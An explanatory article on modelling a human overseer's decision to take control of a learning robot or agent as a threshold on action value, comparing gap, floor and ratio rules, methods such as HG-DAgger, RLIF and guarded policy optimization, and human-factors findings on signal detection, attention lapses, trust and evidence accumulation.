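# Modelling a Human Overseer's Decision to Take Control as a Threshold on Action Value

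## What a takeover is and how a threshold can explain it

Many robots and software agents work while a person, the overseer, watches them and can take control at any moment. The overseer might be the safety driver in a self-driving test car, or an operator standing beside a robot arm while it learns to fit a peg into a hole. A takeover is the moment when the overseer replaces the agent's control with their own or stops the agent. A silence is any time step in which the overseer could have taken over but did not.

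Robot-learning researchers use takeovers as training data as well as for safety. A person who grabs the wheel is judging what the car was doing, and a person who leaves the wheel alone is also judging it, though less explicitly. Threshold models express this as a formula in which the overseer tolerates the agent's behaviour while it is good enough, and takes over once it falls too far short of what they would have done themselves. Researchers can use the formula to infer what an overseer cares about from a record of takeovers, or to simulate an overseer with assumed preferences in place of a real one.

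### What the record contains

Suppose a delivery cart is driving itself along a pavement towards a blind corner while a person watches with a joystick in hand. Every half second, the cart chooses whether to go slow and wide, keep steady, go fast, or cut the corner.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), a method for training robots from takeovers, records four things at every time step: the state, the robot's action, the human's action, and the next state. The state is the part of the situation that matters to the choice, which in this drive is the cart's position and speed and what is visible of the corner. An action is what the robot or the human does with the controls during that step. The human's action is undefined whenever the human doesn't intervene.

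Suppose the cart chooses steady, steady, fast, and then starts to cut the corner. The overseer then pushes the joystick and steers slow and wide. The first three lines of the log have an empty human column. The fourth has "cut the corner" in the robot's column and "slow and wide" in the human's. The corrective action is what the overseer does with the controls after taking over, and it may continue for several more lines before the cart gets control back.

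Some overseers can only press an emergency stop, which ends the episode without supplying a corrective action. The fourth line of the cart's log would then hold the state, the cart's choice and a mark for the stop, and there would be no fifth line. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study this case in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* because it is the simplest form of human supervision to deploy. They point out that a stop shows that a behaviour should not continue but not what should replace it. A learner can tell from the joystick log that cutting the corner was unacceptable and that going slow and wide was the remedy, but the button log would show only that cutting the corner was unacceptable.

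Pressing the button takes less skill, though. A person can see that a cart is about to make a mistake without being able to drive it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases its training method on the observation that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it optimally.

### Action value

Neither log contains the overseer's reasons. To reconstruct them, modellers use the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. After each step, the agent receives a reward, a number for how good that step was, such as a small positive number for progress along the pavement or a large negative one for hitting someone. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With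 γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 four decisions from now counts as 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6.

The action value Q(s,a) adds these up. Start in state s, take action a, follow some policy from then on, and average over whatever chance brings:

Q(s,a) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the one after it, and so on. Luo and colleagues use this standard definition. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How To Guide Your Learner*, sum over a fixed number of steps and leave out the discount, which changes the numbers and not the idea. The idea is that a choice carries its later consequences with it. Cutting the corner does no harm in the first half second and even gains some ground. Its value is low because of who may be standing on the other side.

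Unlike textbook problems, research on takeovers usually has no specified reward. Korkmaz and Bıyık, like Pronovost and colleagues, assume a robot that does not know the reward. Q(s,a) therefore stands for the overseer's own judgment of how good it is to take action a in state s, including later consequences. Overseers do not have to calculate this value. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) grant that a human expert has no precise value function or threshold in mind, and claim only that people step in much as if they had one.

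### The threshold rule at the corner

The cart's overseer assigns a value to each of the four options, assuming that after this half second the cart will drive as the overseer would. Any difference between the values therefore comes only from the present choice.

| Cart's action | Action value Q | Value gap g | Overseer with tolerance B = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and wide (preferred) | 9.0 | 0 | silence |
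| Steady | 8.6 | 0.4 | silence |
| Fast | 8.0 | 1.0 | silence |
| Cut the corner | 6.5 | 2.5 | takeover |

The value gap g is the value of the overseer's preferred action minus the value of the agent's action. Writing a* for the preferred action:

g(s,a) = Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a)

The tolerance B is the largest gap that the overseer accepts without stepping in. Under the basic threshold rule, the overseer takes over when g(s,a) > B. An overseer with B = 1.5 would not have chosen to go steady, let alone fast, but accepts both. Cutting the corner has a gap of 2.5, so the overseer takes over with the joystick. The state-action pairs that the overseer accepts make up the good-enough region, which at this corner contains three of the four options. A stricter overseer with B = 0.5 would also take over when the cart went fast. Raising B to 3 would make all four options acceptable. Real people are less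 exact, and many models make a takeover likely above the threshold instead of certain.

B may be above zero because intervening takes effort, so an overseer who knows a better action may still not take over. In their own model, Korkmaz and Bıyık represent this effort by subtracting a constant c from the gap. When stepping in is hard, only a very large gap makes it worthwhile, and when it takes no effort the human may intervene continually. B may also be above zero because the overseer is indifferent between actions that are good enough. Spencer and colleagues had in mind tasks such as driving, which people can do acceptably in several ways without caring which one is used.

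Liu and colleagues derive a threshold more formally. They imagine a teacher who wants the learner's total reward to end up as close as possible to the expert's, and who knows that the learner copies imperfectly. At each state, the loss from leaving the learner in charge is the value gap. Putting the expert in charge also loses some value, because the learner must then copy the expert's action and will sometimes get it wrong. Liu and colleagues bound this second loss by Δε, where Δ is the most value that can be at stake and ε is the learner's error rate in copying. The teacher should therefore bring in the expert when the gap reaches Δε and leave the learner in charge below it. Since Δ is unknown in practice, they replace Δε with an adjustable threshold.

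This is the plainest published form of the rule, and it is a recommendation for when an expert should take control. In a driving simulator and in Atari games, a computed criterion determines when the expert takes over. Liu and colleagues wanted such a criterion partly because they thought human timing was too random to rely on. Nothing in the derivation supports using the same inequality to explain what people do.

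A threshold on action value has the advantage of taking consequences into account. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop, and then making the same motion towards a plastic jar. Most people would be readier to step in for the glass jar. A threshold on Q can explain this difference because a broken jar lowers Q and a dented one hardly does, while a rule based only on the arm's motion would treat both cases the same.

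### Why modellers wanted the rule

Behavioural cloning, the oldest way to teach a robot by example, records an expert doing the task and trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state. Small errors take the robot to states the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to copy, and the errors compound. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the learner control the robot and asks the expert to label the states it reaches with the right action. People find this awkward because they have to supply steering commands to a car that may not follow them.

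In *HG-DAgger* (HG for "human-gated"), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the person decide when to switch control. The learner drives until the expert sees it get into an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. In their road tests, the driver took over by turning the wheel and handed back control with a button. They first trained the policy on 10,000 expert actions, then over five more rounds, adding from each only the expert's actions during recoveries. On a course with simulated parked cars, HG-DAgger had no collisions and no road departures, while DAgger had one of each. The test covered so little driving that they call the comparison only a heuristic.

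Kelly and colleagues describe a "permitted set" of states, with a takeover whenever the car leaves it. A set of states cannot distinguish between the four options at the cart's corner, because the cart is in the same state whichever it is about to choose. The set therefore permits all four or none. Kelly and colleagues also logged the learner's doubt at each takeover, measured as the disagreement within a group of neural networks, and averaged the last quarter of the entries to get a risk threshold. In simulation, drives that began below this threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as drives that began above it. The moments of takeover therefore contained information about the boundary and about danger, but the policy's training used neither this information nor the long stretches in which the expert watched without taking over.

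Spencer and colleagues use a toy problem to show how learning only from corrections can fail. A learner must go left or right at a first junction. Left leads to a second junction, which the expert considers bad, so the expert takes over there every time and demonstrates a left turn. A learner trained only on these corrections can learn to turn left at the second junction perfectly and still keep turning left at the first, so the expert has to take over on every run. Turning right at the first junction would avoid the takeover, but no correction shows this because the expert is never in control there. The only evidence of the earlier mistake is that a takeover followed it.

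Another comparison used a real one-tenth-scale car learning to take a right turn with a human expert. The learner that copied only corrections stopped colliding after 223 samples of expert control, while a learner that also used when the expert did and didn't take over needed 311. But the corrections-only learner's steering was about 60% jerkier. The suggested cause is that most of what it had copied was people swerving out of trouble. One corner and one small car are thin evidence, but this explanation is plausible in other settings too, because overseers tend to make corrections when something is going wrong.

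Luo and colleagues make the same point with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The policy should learn to avoid situations that require slamming on the brakes, rather than learn to slam on them. Human corrections can also be clumsy, and *ROVE* (2026), which concerns remotely operated humanoid robots, assumes that recordings of takeovers vary in quality. The decision to step in may be sound even when the correction that follows is poor.

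Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning from Interventions* that an expert's choice not to intervene carries information about the state, the action, or both, just as an intervention does. This idea has spread slowly. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that most work on corrections still treats them as new demonstrations, or as a preference for the corrected path over the original, and ignores the decision to intervene. They describe the timing of feedback as "a threshold on human tolerance for error", which is the threshold rule in words.

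The rule is also used to simulate overseers, and this second use has probably done as much as the first to make it popular. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-OIL* that most developers test their algorithms on simulated overseers because trials with people are slow and expensive. A simulated overseer needs an explicit rule for when to step in. Luo and colleagues used such a rule to measure how much the timing of takeovers matters. Their learner's only reward signal was a penalty for the step just before each takeover. They tested it on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, scored on a scale where 100 is the performance of a reference expert. Averaged over three levels of expert skill, the learner scored about 78 when the programmed expert stepped in according to a value gap and about 35 when the expert stepped in at random.

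That expert was built to follow a threshold, so the experiment measures how much a learner gains if overseers behave this way. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the assumption on eight people supervising a simulated robot. The value of the individual action, as estimated by a trained value function, was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments, and people tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled.

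## What the overseer compares with the threshold

The cart's overseer compared a value gap with a tolerance. Modellers have also compared other quantities with the threshold. The choice affects which of the cart's actions lead to a takeover and how much the overseer has to see and know.

The least demanding rule is a floor on the value of the agent's action. The overseer takes over when

Q(s,a) < F

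where F is the lowest value they will accept. They need some idea of what the agent is doing and how it is likely to turn out, but they don't need a better plan. Someone who has never driven the cart could apply a floor, as long as their sense of "good enough" stays the same on an empty street and a crowded one.

The gap rule, Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a) > B, also requires the overseer to know what they would do instead and how good that would be. A ratio rule needs the same knowledge. The overseer takes over when

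Q(s,a) < α × Q(s,a*)

with α a little below 1, so that the agent's action must be, say, 97% as good as the overseer's.

All of these rules assume that the overseer can see the agent's action, but a person on the pavement sees the cart turn only after it has started turning. Korkmaz and Bıyık's overseer therefore decides beforehand, using the actions a′ that they expect from the robot:

Q(s,a*) − average of Q(s,a′) > B

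Suppose the overseer thinks the cart has an 80% chance of keeping steady and a 20% chance of cutting the corner. The average is 8.18 and the gap is 0.82, so they leave the cart alone, even if it is about to cut the corner. An overseer who has watched it cut corners all morning might put the chance of cutting at 70%. The gap is then 1.87, so they take over, even if the cart was going to keep steady.

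A rule that checks only the agent's own action against a threshold can still depend on a comparison with another action. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the agent asks for help when a learned score for its own action, where higher means worse, rises above a threshold. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes this score as an approximation of the human's takeover rule that flags departures from the expert's action. The comparison with the expert happens during training, so nobody has to supply an alternative action when the agent is running. Once the expert has taken over, the agent can see the expert's action, and it stops asking for help when its own choice is close enough to it.

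### Where the rules disagree

Two more situations help separate the rules. In the first, a van has blocked most of the pavement and people are squeezing past it. The cart's best action is to wait, which is worth only 6.0. In the second, the cart reaches a long empty stretch where driving on is worth 12.0, but it dawdles, which is worth 9.0.

| Situation and cart's action | Best value | Cart's value | Floor, F = 7 | Gap, B = 1.5 | Ratio, α = 0.97 |
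|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, slow and wide | 9.0 | 9.0 | silence | silence | silence |
| Corner, steady | 9.0 | 8.6 | silence | silence | takeover |
| Corner, fast | 9.0 | 8.0 | silence | silence | takeover |
| Corner, cut | 9.0 | 6.5 | takeover | takeover | takeover |
| Blocked pavement, wait | 6.0 | 6.0 | takeover | silence | silence |
| Empty stretch, dawdle | 12.0 | 9.0 | silence | takeover | takeover |

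At the blocked pavement, the floor triggers a takeover even though the cart is acting perfectly. The overseer gains nothing by taking over, because they could only make the cart wait too. On the empty stretch, the cart can lose 3.0 in value without triggering a takeover, which is more than it would lose by cutting the corner.

The floor makes more sense for an overseer who has only an emergency stop. Suppose pressing the button ends the drive and someone wheels the cart home, and this outcome is worth 7 wherever the cart stops. The overseer should then press the button whenever the cart's action is worth less than 7, however well the cart is driving. The floor then works as a gap rule with zero tolerance that always compares the cart's action with stopping.

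The gap rule fits an overseer who can drive and takes over to do better. Its weakness is that B is in the same units as the values, so if the rewards on another task are ten times larger, B has to be ten times larger too. A ratio rule avoids this, which is useful when one overseer model has to supervise several tasks, but it has other difficulties.

### The simulated overseer in RLIF

Luo and colleagues first describe their programmed overseer with a gap. The overseer takes over with probability β if

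Q_ref(s, a_exp) > Q_ref(s, a) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Here a is the agent's action, a_exp is the action the programmed expert would take, and δ does the job of the tolerance B. Q_ref is a reference value function, trained separately from the expert's own policy. In practice they found a relative comparison effective, and replaced the condition with

α × Q_ref(s, a_exp) > Q_ref(s, a)

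setting α to about 0.97 and β to about 0.95.

At the cart's corner, 0.97 × 9.0 is 8.73. Keeping steady is worth 8.6, so this overseer takes over 95% of the time when the cart keeps steady. The rule gives a tolerance of 0.27 at this corner, less than a fifth of the 1.5 that the cart's overseer allows. This overseer takes over even from a perfect cart in 5% of steps, so the chance of at least one takeover in twenty decisions, or ten seconds of driving, is about 64%.

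Teegavarapu and colleagues show how to convert a ratio of values into a number of wasted steps. If a task gives a reward only when the robot reaches its goal, each extra step on the way multiplies the value by γ. With γ = 0.99, the discount that Luo and colleagues use in training, a ratio of 0.97 corresponds to about three extra steps. With the cart's γ of 0.9, a single wasted step reduces the value by 10%, so an overseer with α = 0.97 wouldn't tolerate even one. The same α can therefore allow several wasted steps on one task and none on another.

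The result of the ratio rule also changes if a constant is added to every reward. Suppose the cart receives an extra reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, this adds 10 to every value. The gaps between values and the best way to drive stay the same, but the threshold becomes 0.97 × 19.0 = 18.43, so keeping steady, now worth 18.6, is acceptable. The rule also fails when the best action has a negative value. If that value is −2, the threshold is 0.97 × −2 = −1.94, which is greater than −2, so the rule calls for a takeover even when the agent takes the best action. Luo and colleagues illustrate their method in a small grid world where no reward is positive, and only the version with δ gives sensible answers there.

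Because Q_ref is separate from the acting policy, the programmed expert can judge actions better than it performs them. On a simulated two-legged walker, again scored so that 100 matches a reference expert, Luo and colleagues paired experts of different skill with reference value functions of different quality. The weakest expert scored about 20 on its own, but its learner scored about 34 with the worst value function and 103 with the best. The strongest expert scored about 110, and its learner scored about 79 with the worst value function and 109 with the best. The learner therefore did better with the weakest expert and the best value function than with the strongest expert and the worst value function, although the runs behind the score of 79 varied enormously.

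The rule compares the agent's action with a_exp, the action the expert would actually take, so a clumsy expert is more tolerant. Suppose the cart's overseer handles the joystick so badly that their own attempt at the corner would be worth only 8.0. The gap between that and cutting the corner is then exactly 1.5, which is not above the tolerance, so they let the cart cut the corner. An overseer who compared the cart with the best possible driver would step in. A modeller who has only takeover records can't tell directly which comparison a person was making.

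Real corrections suggest that the difference matters. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. In the rest, a gap rule that used the person's own action would have given no reason to take over. The values came from a trained network, though, and the participants may have been doing the task a different way, such as grasping an object from the other side. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may not fully represent real people.

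### A trained network as the overseer

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) replaces the person with a trained network, the teacher, which oversees a second network, the student, as the student learns. Both networks propose an action at every step, and a rule determines which action is carried out.

They wanted an alternative to rules that take over whenever the student acts differently from the teacher. In their example, a car is stuck behind a slow vehicle. The student wants to overtake and the teacher prefers to follow, so a rule based on similarity of actions hands control to the teacher every time and the car never gets past. Their value rule gives the teacher control when

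V_T(s) − average of Q_T(s,a) over the student's actions > B

Q_T is the value of an action if the teacher drives from the next step on, and V_T(s) is the average of Q_T over the actions the teacher might choose. If overtaking has a high enough value, the student is allowed to overtake.

The rule has the same form as Korkmaz and Bıyık's, but uses the student's actual probabilities instead of a person's expectations. A network can read these probabilities from the student, while a human overseer has to guess them. The rule averages over the student's possible actions, so it doesn't depend on which one the student then draws. A cart that cuts the corner one time in five has an average gap of 0.82 and keeps control, even when it cuts the corner.

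In the working version, ten copies of the value network start from different random settings and train on the same data. The teacher takes over if their average estimate of the gap exceeds 1.2, or if the variance of their estimates for the student's action exceeds 2.5. High variance suggests that the student has reached a situation the training data covers poorly. A takeover triggered by variance isn't evidence about whether the student's action was bad, so fitting a value threshold to all the takeovers would mix two causes. Xue and colleagues chose both numbers to keep the teacher in control less than 5% of the time, not to estimate anyone's tolerance.

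They also prove a bound on how much the arrangement can cost. Write J for the average total discounted reward from a whole run. Then

J(shared driving) ≥ J(teacher) − (1 − w) × B/(1 − γ)

where w is the teacher's share of control, weighted towards states where the two policies differ most. The difference in J is a sum over steps of how much better or worse each action was than the teacher's average choice. When the teacher drives, this is zero on average. When the student drives, it can't be below −B on average, because the teacher would have taken over. Losing B at every step, with each loss discounted, adds up to B/(1 − γ).

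For the cart, with B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, that sum is 15. The whole drive from the corner onwards is worth only 9.0, so the guarantee is of little use at this tolerance. Still, an overseer who accepts a loss of 1.5 at one step may be accepting it at every step.

Xue and colleagues derive a comparable bound for the rule that compares actions, in which the possible loss grows with 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000 instead of 100. The action rule also prevents shared driving from doing much better than the teacher, while the value rule sets no such upper limit. These are worst cases for the shared driving, not for the student on its own. Luo and colleagues prove a bound of similar form on the loss of an agent trained against their programmed overseer, but the proof assumes the version with δ and their experiments used the ratio.

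Xue and colleagues subtract a penalty, weighted by η, from the reward for each crash or departure from the lane. The resulting limit on crashes has three parts: the teacher's own crash cost, an allowance of (1 − w)B/(η(1 − γ)), and the extra reward the shared driving earns over the teacher, divided by η. Because of the last part, a student that reaches its destination faster may also crash more. Any single threshold on a value that combines progress and danger allows this exchange, and the weight on danger determines how much extra danger a given gain in progress can offset.

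In a driving simulator with 100 training scenes and 50 held-out ones, students under the value rule reached a similar level of performance within 200,000 steps, whether their teacher was good, middling or poor. Two earlier methods did much worse with the weaker teachers. One of them, EGPO, compares actions: it takes over when the student's action is improbable under the teacher's policy. It did best on a pendulum task with only one control, where a slightly imperfect teacher was never far from the right action. It did very badly with a teacher that varied its actions little, because almost anything the student tried looked improbable.

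Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the value rule needs a reward from the environment to train its networks. Their teacher's values are therefore known, unlike a human overseer's.

### Judging states and judging actions

The other earlier method in that comparison, Importance Advising, doesn't use the student's action. It gives the teacher control when the difference between the highest and lowest action values in the current state exceeds a threshold. At the cart's corner the difference is 9.0 − 6.5 = 2.5, so with a threshold of 2 the teacher would take over even from a cart going slow and wide. The difference measures how much could go wrong in the state. This method suits an overseer who can't tell what the agent is about to do and would rather be in control when a mistake would be serious.

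Under another such rule, the overseer takes over when the value of the state falls below a floor. If V(s) is the value of the overseer's preferred action in state s, the blocked pavement has V(s) = 6.0, which is below a floor of 7 whatever the cart does. A learner can use takeovers under this rule to work out which states to avoid, whereas takeovers under the gap rule are evidence about which actions to avoid within a state. If it mistakes a floor takeover for a gap takeover, it will conclude that waiting behind the van was wrong, even though waiting was the best action available.

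A bad state can also result from an earlier choice. The cart may have taken the corner too fast and reached the van with no room to turn back, so that every remaining option is poor. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action may itself carry no chance of a takeover and still lead to states where a takeover is unavoidable. If the overseer doesn't take over after a single action, that therefore doesn't show that they would accept the whole route.

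Labels for recorded drives can also blur the distinction between bad states and bad actions. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes how Spencer and colleagues label states "bad" from shortly before the expert takes over until shortly before they hand back control. The expert is driving for most of that stretch, presumably sensibly, so the label is reasonable for the states but would be wrong for the expert's actions in them.

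The length of a time step also affects what a rule about actions can detect. The cart decides every half second, and cutting the corner for that long loses 2.5 in value. If it decided every twentieth of a second, the same manoeuvre would take ten steps, each losing about 0.25 if the harm were spread evenly and discounting ignored. No single step would come near the tolerance of 1.5, because the value of each one assumes that the overseer drives well from the next step on. The cart could therefore cut the whole corner without a takeover. A tolerance is meaningful only for a given step length, which may partly explain why single-action values hardly separated takeovers from other moments in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

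## What research on human operators says about when people take over

So far, the overseer's tolerance has been a fixed number. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have long asked when operators switch automation off, and psychologists have studied similar decisions in radiologists, drivers and parents. Many of their models also contain a threshold. In some, the threshold changes with circumstances, while in others it is fixed and the overseer's beliefs or attention change instead.

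### Signal detection and rare failures

Signal detection theory deals with decisions based on ambiguous evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains it with the example of judging from a face whether someone is angry. Angry people scowl more on average, but some people scowl when they concentrate, so the observer can't be certain from any degree of scowling. The observer has to choose a point on the scale, called the criterion, and treat every face beyond it as angry. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but misses more angry people.

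The theory separates the criterion from sensitivity (d′), which measures how far apart the two kinds of face are on average, relative to how much each kind varies. Two observers with the same sensitivity can have different criteria. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

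The cart overseer's evidence is an impression of the value gap. Suppose, for simplicity, that at the corner the cart either goes fast, with a gap of 1.0, or cuts the corner, with a gap of 2.5. The overseer's impression varies around the true gap with a standard deviation σ of 0.75, so d′ is (2.5 − 1.0)/0.75 = 2. The criterion is the tolerance the overseer applies to that impression.

The best place for the criterion depends on p, the share of corners that the cart cuts, and on the cost of a miss compared with the cost of a false alarm, which here is a needless takeover. Taking over pays when silence has the higher expected cost. By Bayes' rule, that happens when

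(likelihood of the impression if the cart is cutting) / (likelihood if it is going fast) > L

L = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

L is the likelihood-ratio criterion. On the scale of gaps, it means taking over when the impression exceeds

1.75 + σ × ln(L)/d′

where 1.75 is the midpoint between the two gaps. An observer who only wants to be right as often as possible counts both errors equally, so the cost fraction drops out. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the criterion for that case, ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ standard deviations from the midpoint.

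Suppose the cart cuts 2% of its corners and a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless takeover. Then L = 49 × 1/50 = 0.98, and the overseer should step in as soon as the impression fits cutting about as well as it fits going fast. If a software update reduces cut corners to 0.2%, L rises to 499 × 1/50, or about 10, so the impression has to fit cutting about ten times as well as it fits going fast.

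| Share of corners cut | L | Best tolerance | Cut corners caught | Fast corners needlessly taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 0.51 | 1.50 | 91% | 25% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1.74 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 9.98 | 2.61 | 44% | 1.6% |

The cart overseer's tolerance of 1.5 suits someone who expects about one corner in 27 to go wrong. The overseer of the most reliable cart lets more than half of the cut corners pass, and does better as a result. Over a thousand corners, staying at 1.74 would do as much harm as about 176 needless takeovers, while moving to 2.61 does as much as about 72.

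The action values are the same in all three rows. A modeller who assumed a fixed B would have to explain the overseer's growing leniency another way, perhaps by concluding that the overseer had stopped minding cut corners.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established this for visual search. When they reduced the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review later studies and describe a consistent finding that people's criterion for reporting a target shifts, while sensitivity accounts for little of the change. Training gives little protection, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect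 with probe trials* cites the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers. It also cites the effect in drivers, who notice road hazards less often when hazards become rare.

Searching differs from overseeing, though, because someone looking for a weapon in an image of a suitcase can also miss it by giving up too early, while an overseer with one cart in view has nothing to search. The road-hazard studies are closer to the overseer's task, and in one of them, as Caruso and colleagues note, people became reluctant to report rare hazards only when they received feedback on their accuracy. In experiments where people sorted items into categories one at a time without feedback, they instead widened a category to include more items as it became rarer.

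An overseer who stays silent sees how the cart's choice turned out, and it usually turns out well. After a takeover, they rarely learn what the cart would have done, so they may never find out that the takeover was needless. If the results from search tasks carry over, the long run of harmless silences should make the overseer more lenient. A person who reviews recordings and never learns the outcomes might instead grow stricter as the cart improves, and begin to count going fast as a failure. Both predictions are extrapolations from laboratory tasks in which nobody was in charge of a machine.

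Experimenters can also use feedback to shift the criterion deliberately. In a simulated mammography screening task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated misses made people too ready to report a cancer even though cancers were rare. An overseer whose supervisor talks only about the failures the overseer let through might likewise become too ready to take control, even if the cart had not changed.

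### Lapses of attention

Overseers miss some failures because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses. Other tasks also compete for attention. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, link non-driving-related tasks (NDRTs) to changes in where drivers look and how they respond after driving automation fails without warning.

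A threshold model can include lapses with one more number. If λ is the chance that the overseer isn't attending at a given step, then

P(takeover) = (1 − λ) × P(impression of the gap > B)

With λ = 0.3, the overseer with a tolerance of 1.74 catches 59% of cut corners instead of 84%, and their needless takeovers fall from 16% to 11%. An analyst who applied signal detection theory to the new rates would find a d′ of about 1.4 instead of 2, and a criterion shifted half a standard deviation towards not intervening, even though the overseer's eyesight and tolerance have not changed.

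This complicates research on the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection during a long watch, which *Beyond detection rate* examines with signal detection theory. It also matters for the dispute about rare targets. If lapses explained the whole effect, sensitivity should appear to fall as targets become rarer, but most of the studies Caruso and colleagues review don't find that.

Very large gaps distinguish a raised tolerance from lapses of attention more clearly. An overseer who has raised their tolerance to 2.61 will still take over almost every time the gap is 5, while one whose attention lapses 30% of the time will miss that gap 30% of the time, however dangerous it is. A modeller who finds that an overseer fails to take over at very large gaps can therefore suspect lapses and keep the assumption of a fixed tolerance.

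### Trust and self-confidence

An overseer who takes over has to drive, so the decision also depends on how well they think they can drive. Lee and Moray (1994), in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant who could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Operators generally used the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and took manual control when they trusted it less. Individual operators were also biased towards one or the other.

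In the threshold rule, trust corresponds to the value the overseer expects from the agent, and self-confidence to the value they expect from their own driving. The overseer takes over when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than B. This is close to Korkmaz and Bıyık's rule, in which the overseer judges the robot by the actions they expect from it.

The overseer who puts the chance of a cut corner at 70% expects about 7.1 from the cart. With a tolerance of 1.5, they take over if they expect 9.0 from their own driving, but not if they are clumsy with the joystick and expect only 8.0. Practice with the joystick would therefore make a clumsy overseer take over more often, which a modeller could mistake for a drop in tolerance.

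Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, emphasize calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. People who trust automation too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little refuse useful help. Poor calibration can make an overseer take over too rarely or too often even if the threshold B stays fixed, because the overseer is comparing a wrong estimate of the action's value with B.

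This is a reason to keep the tolerance constant and let beliefs vary. The drawback is that a takeover at this corner then depends partly on what the cart did at earlier corners, so the current state and action alone no longer determine whether the overseer steps in.

### Evidence that builds up

In the models above, the overseer judges one impression at a time. In evidence accumulation models, the overseer keeps a running total that each observation raises or lowers, and takes over when the total reaches a bound.

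Suppose the cart's overseer keeps a running total that never drops below zero, adds g − 1.0 to it at every half-second step, where g is the gap, and takes over when it reaches 3.0. When the cart is cutting a corner, the gap is 2.5, so the total grows by 1.5 a step and the overseer takes over after two steps. With a gap of 1.5, the total grows by 0.5 a step and the overseer takes over after six steps. Going fast has a gap of 1.0, which adds nothing to the total, so the overseer never takes over because of speed alone.

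The model has two settings, while the basic rule has one. The first, 1.0, sets how bad the behaviour must be before it counts, and the second, 3.0, sets how much of it the overseer will tolerate. A gap of exactly 1.5 triggers a takeover after three seconds in this model, but never does under the basic rule with B = 1.5.

The interpretation of the log also changes. When the cart starts cutting the corner, the overseer does not intervene at the first step but takes over at the second, although the gap is 2.5 both times. A fixed threshold on single actions cannot produce both entries without added noise. If each entry is interpreted separately, the first is evidence that a gap of 2.5 is acceptable and the second is evidence that it isn't.

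Accumulation also avoids the problem that short time steps cause for a threshold on single actions. With steps of a twentieth of a second, cutting the corner has a gap of about 0.25 per step, and the overseer subtracts 0.1 per step instead of 1.0. The total grows by 0.15 per step and reaches 3.0 after twenty steps, which is one second, the same as before.

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, built a model of this kind for drivers whose car doesn't brake when it should. The evidence is looming, the growth of the car ahead in the driver's view. Dividing the speed at which its image grows by the size of the image gives a number that rises as a collision gets closer. The total, A, changes according to

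dA/dt = k × ε(t) − m + noise

and the driver brakes when A reaches 1. Here ε(t) is the looming the driver sees minus the looming they expected, k is the gain, which sets how strongly that surprise counts, and m collects all other evidence for or against braking. In the cart example, the 1.0 that the overseer subtracts at each step does the work of m.

To test the model, 49 drivers followed a van in a moving simulator. The first drive used ordinary cruise control, which only holds the speed. The second used adaptive cruise control, which also slows the car to keep its distance. The van braked six times in each drive, and on the third and sixth occasions in the second drive the adaptive system did nothing and gave no warning. Drivers braked sooner when the van braked harder, as accumulation implies. They braked later after the adaptive system failed than under ordinary cruise control.

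One explanation for the delay is that drivers expect the adaptive system to brake. Only looming beyond what a working system would have allowed then counts as evidence, so the accumulated evidence grows more slowly. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted the bound and the model's other settings to the drives with ordinary cruise control. When they then changed only the expectation, the model predicted the average braking time after a silent failure fairly well. The drivers' accounts are consistent with this explanation. Asked what first alarmed them, 27 of the 49 said that the system hadn't handled the situation as they expected, and nine didn't notice a failure.

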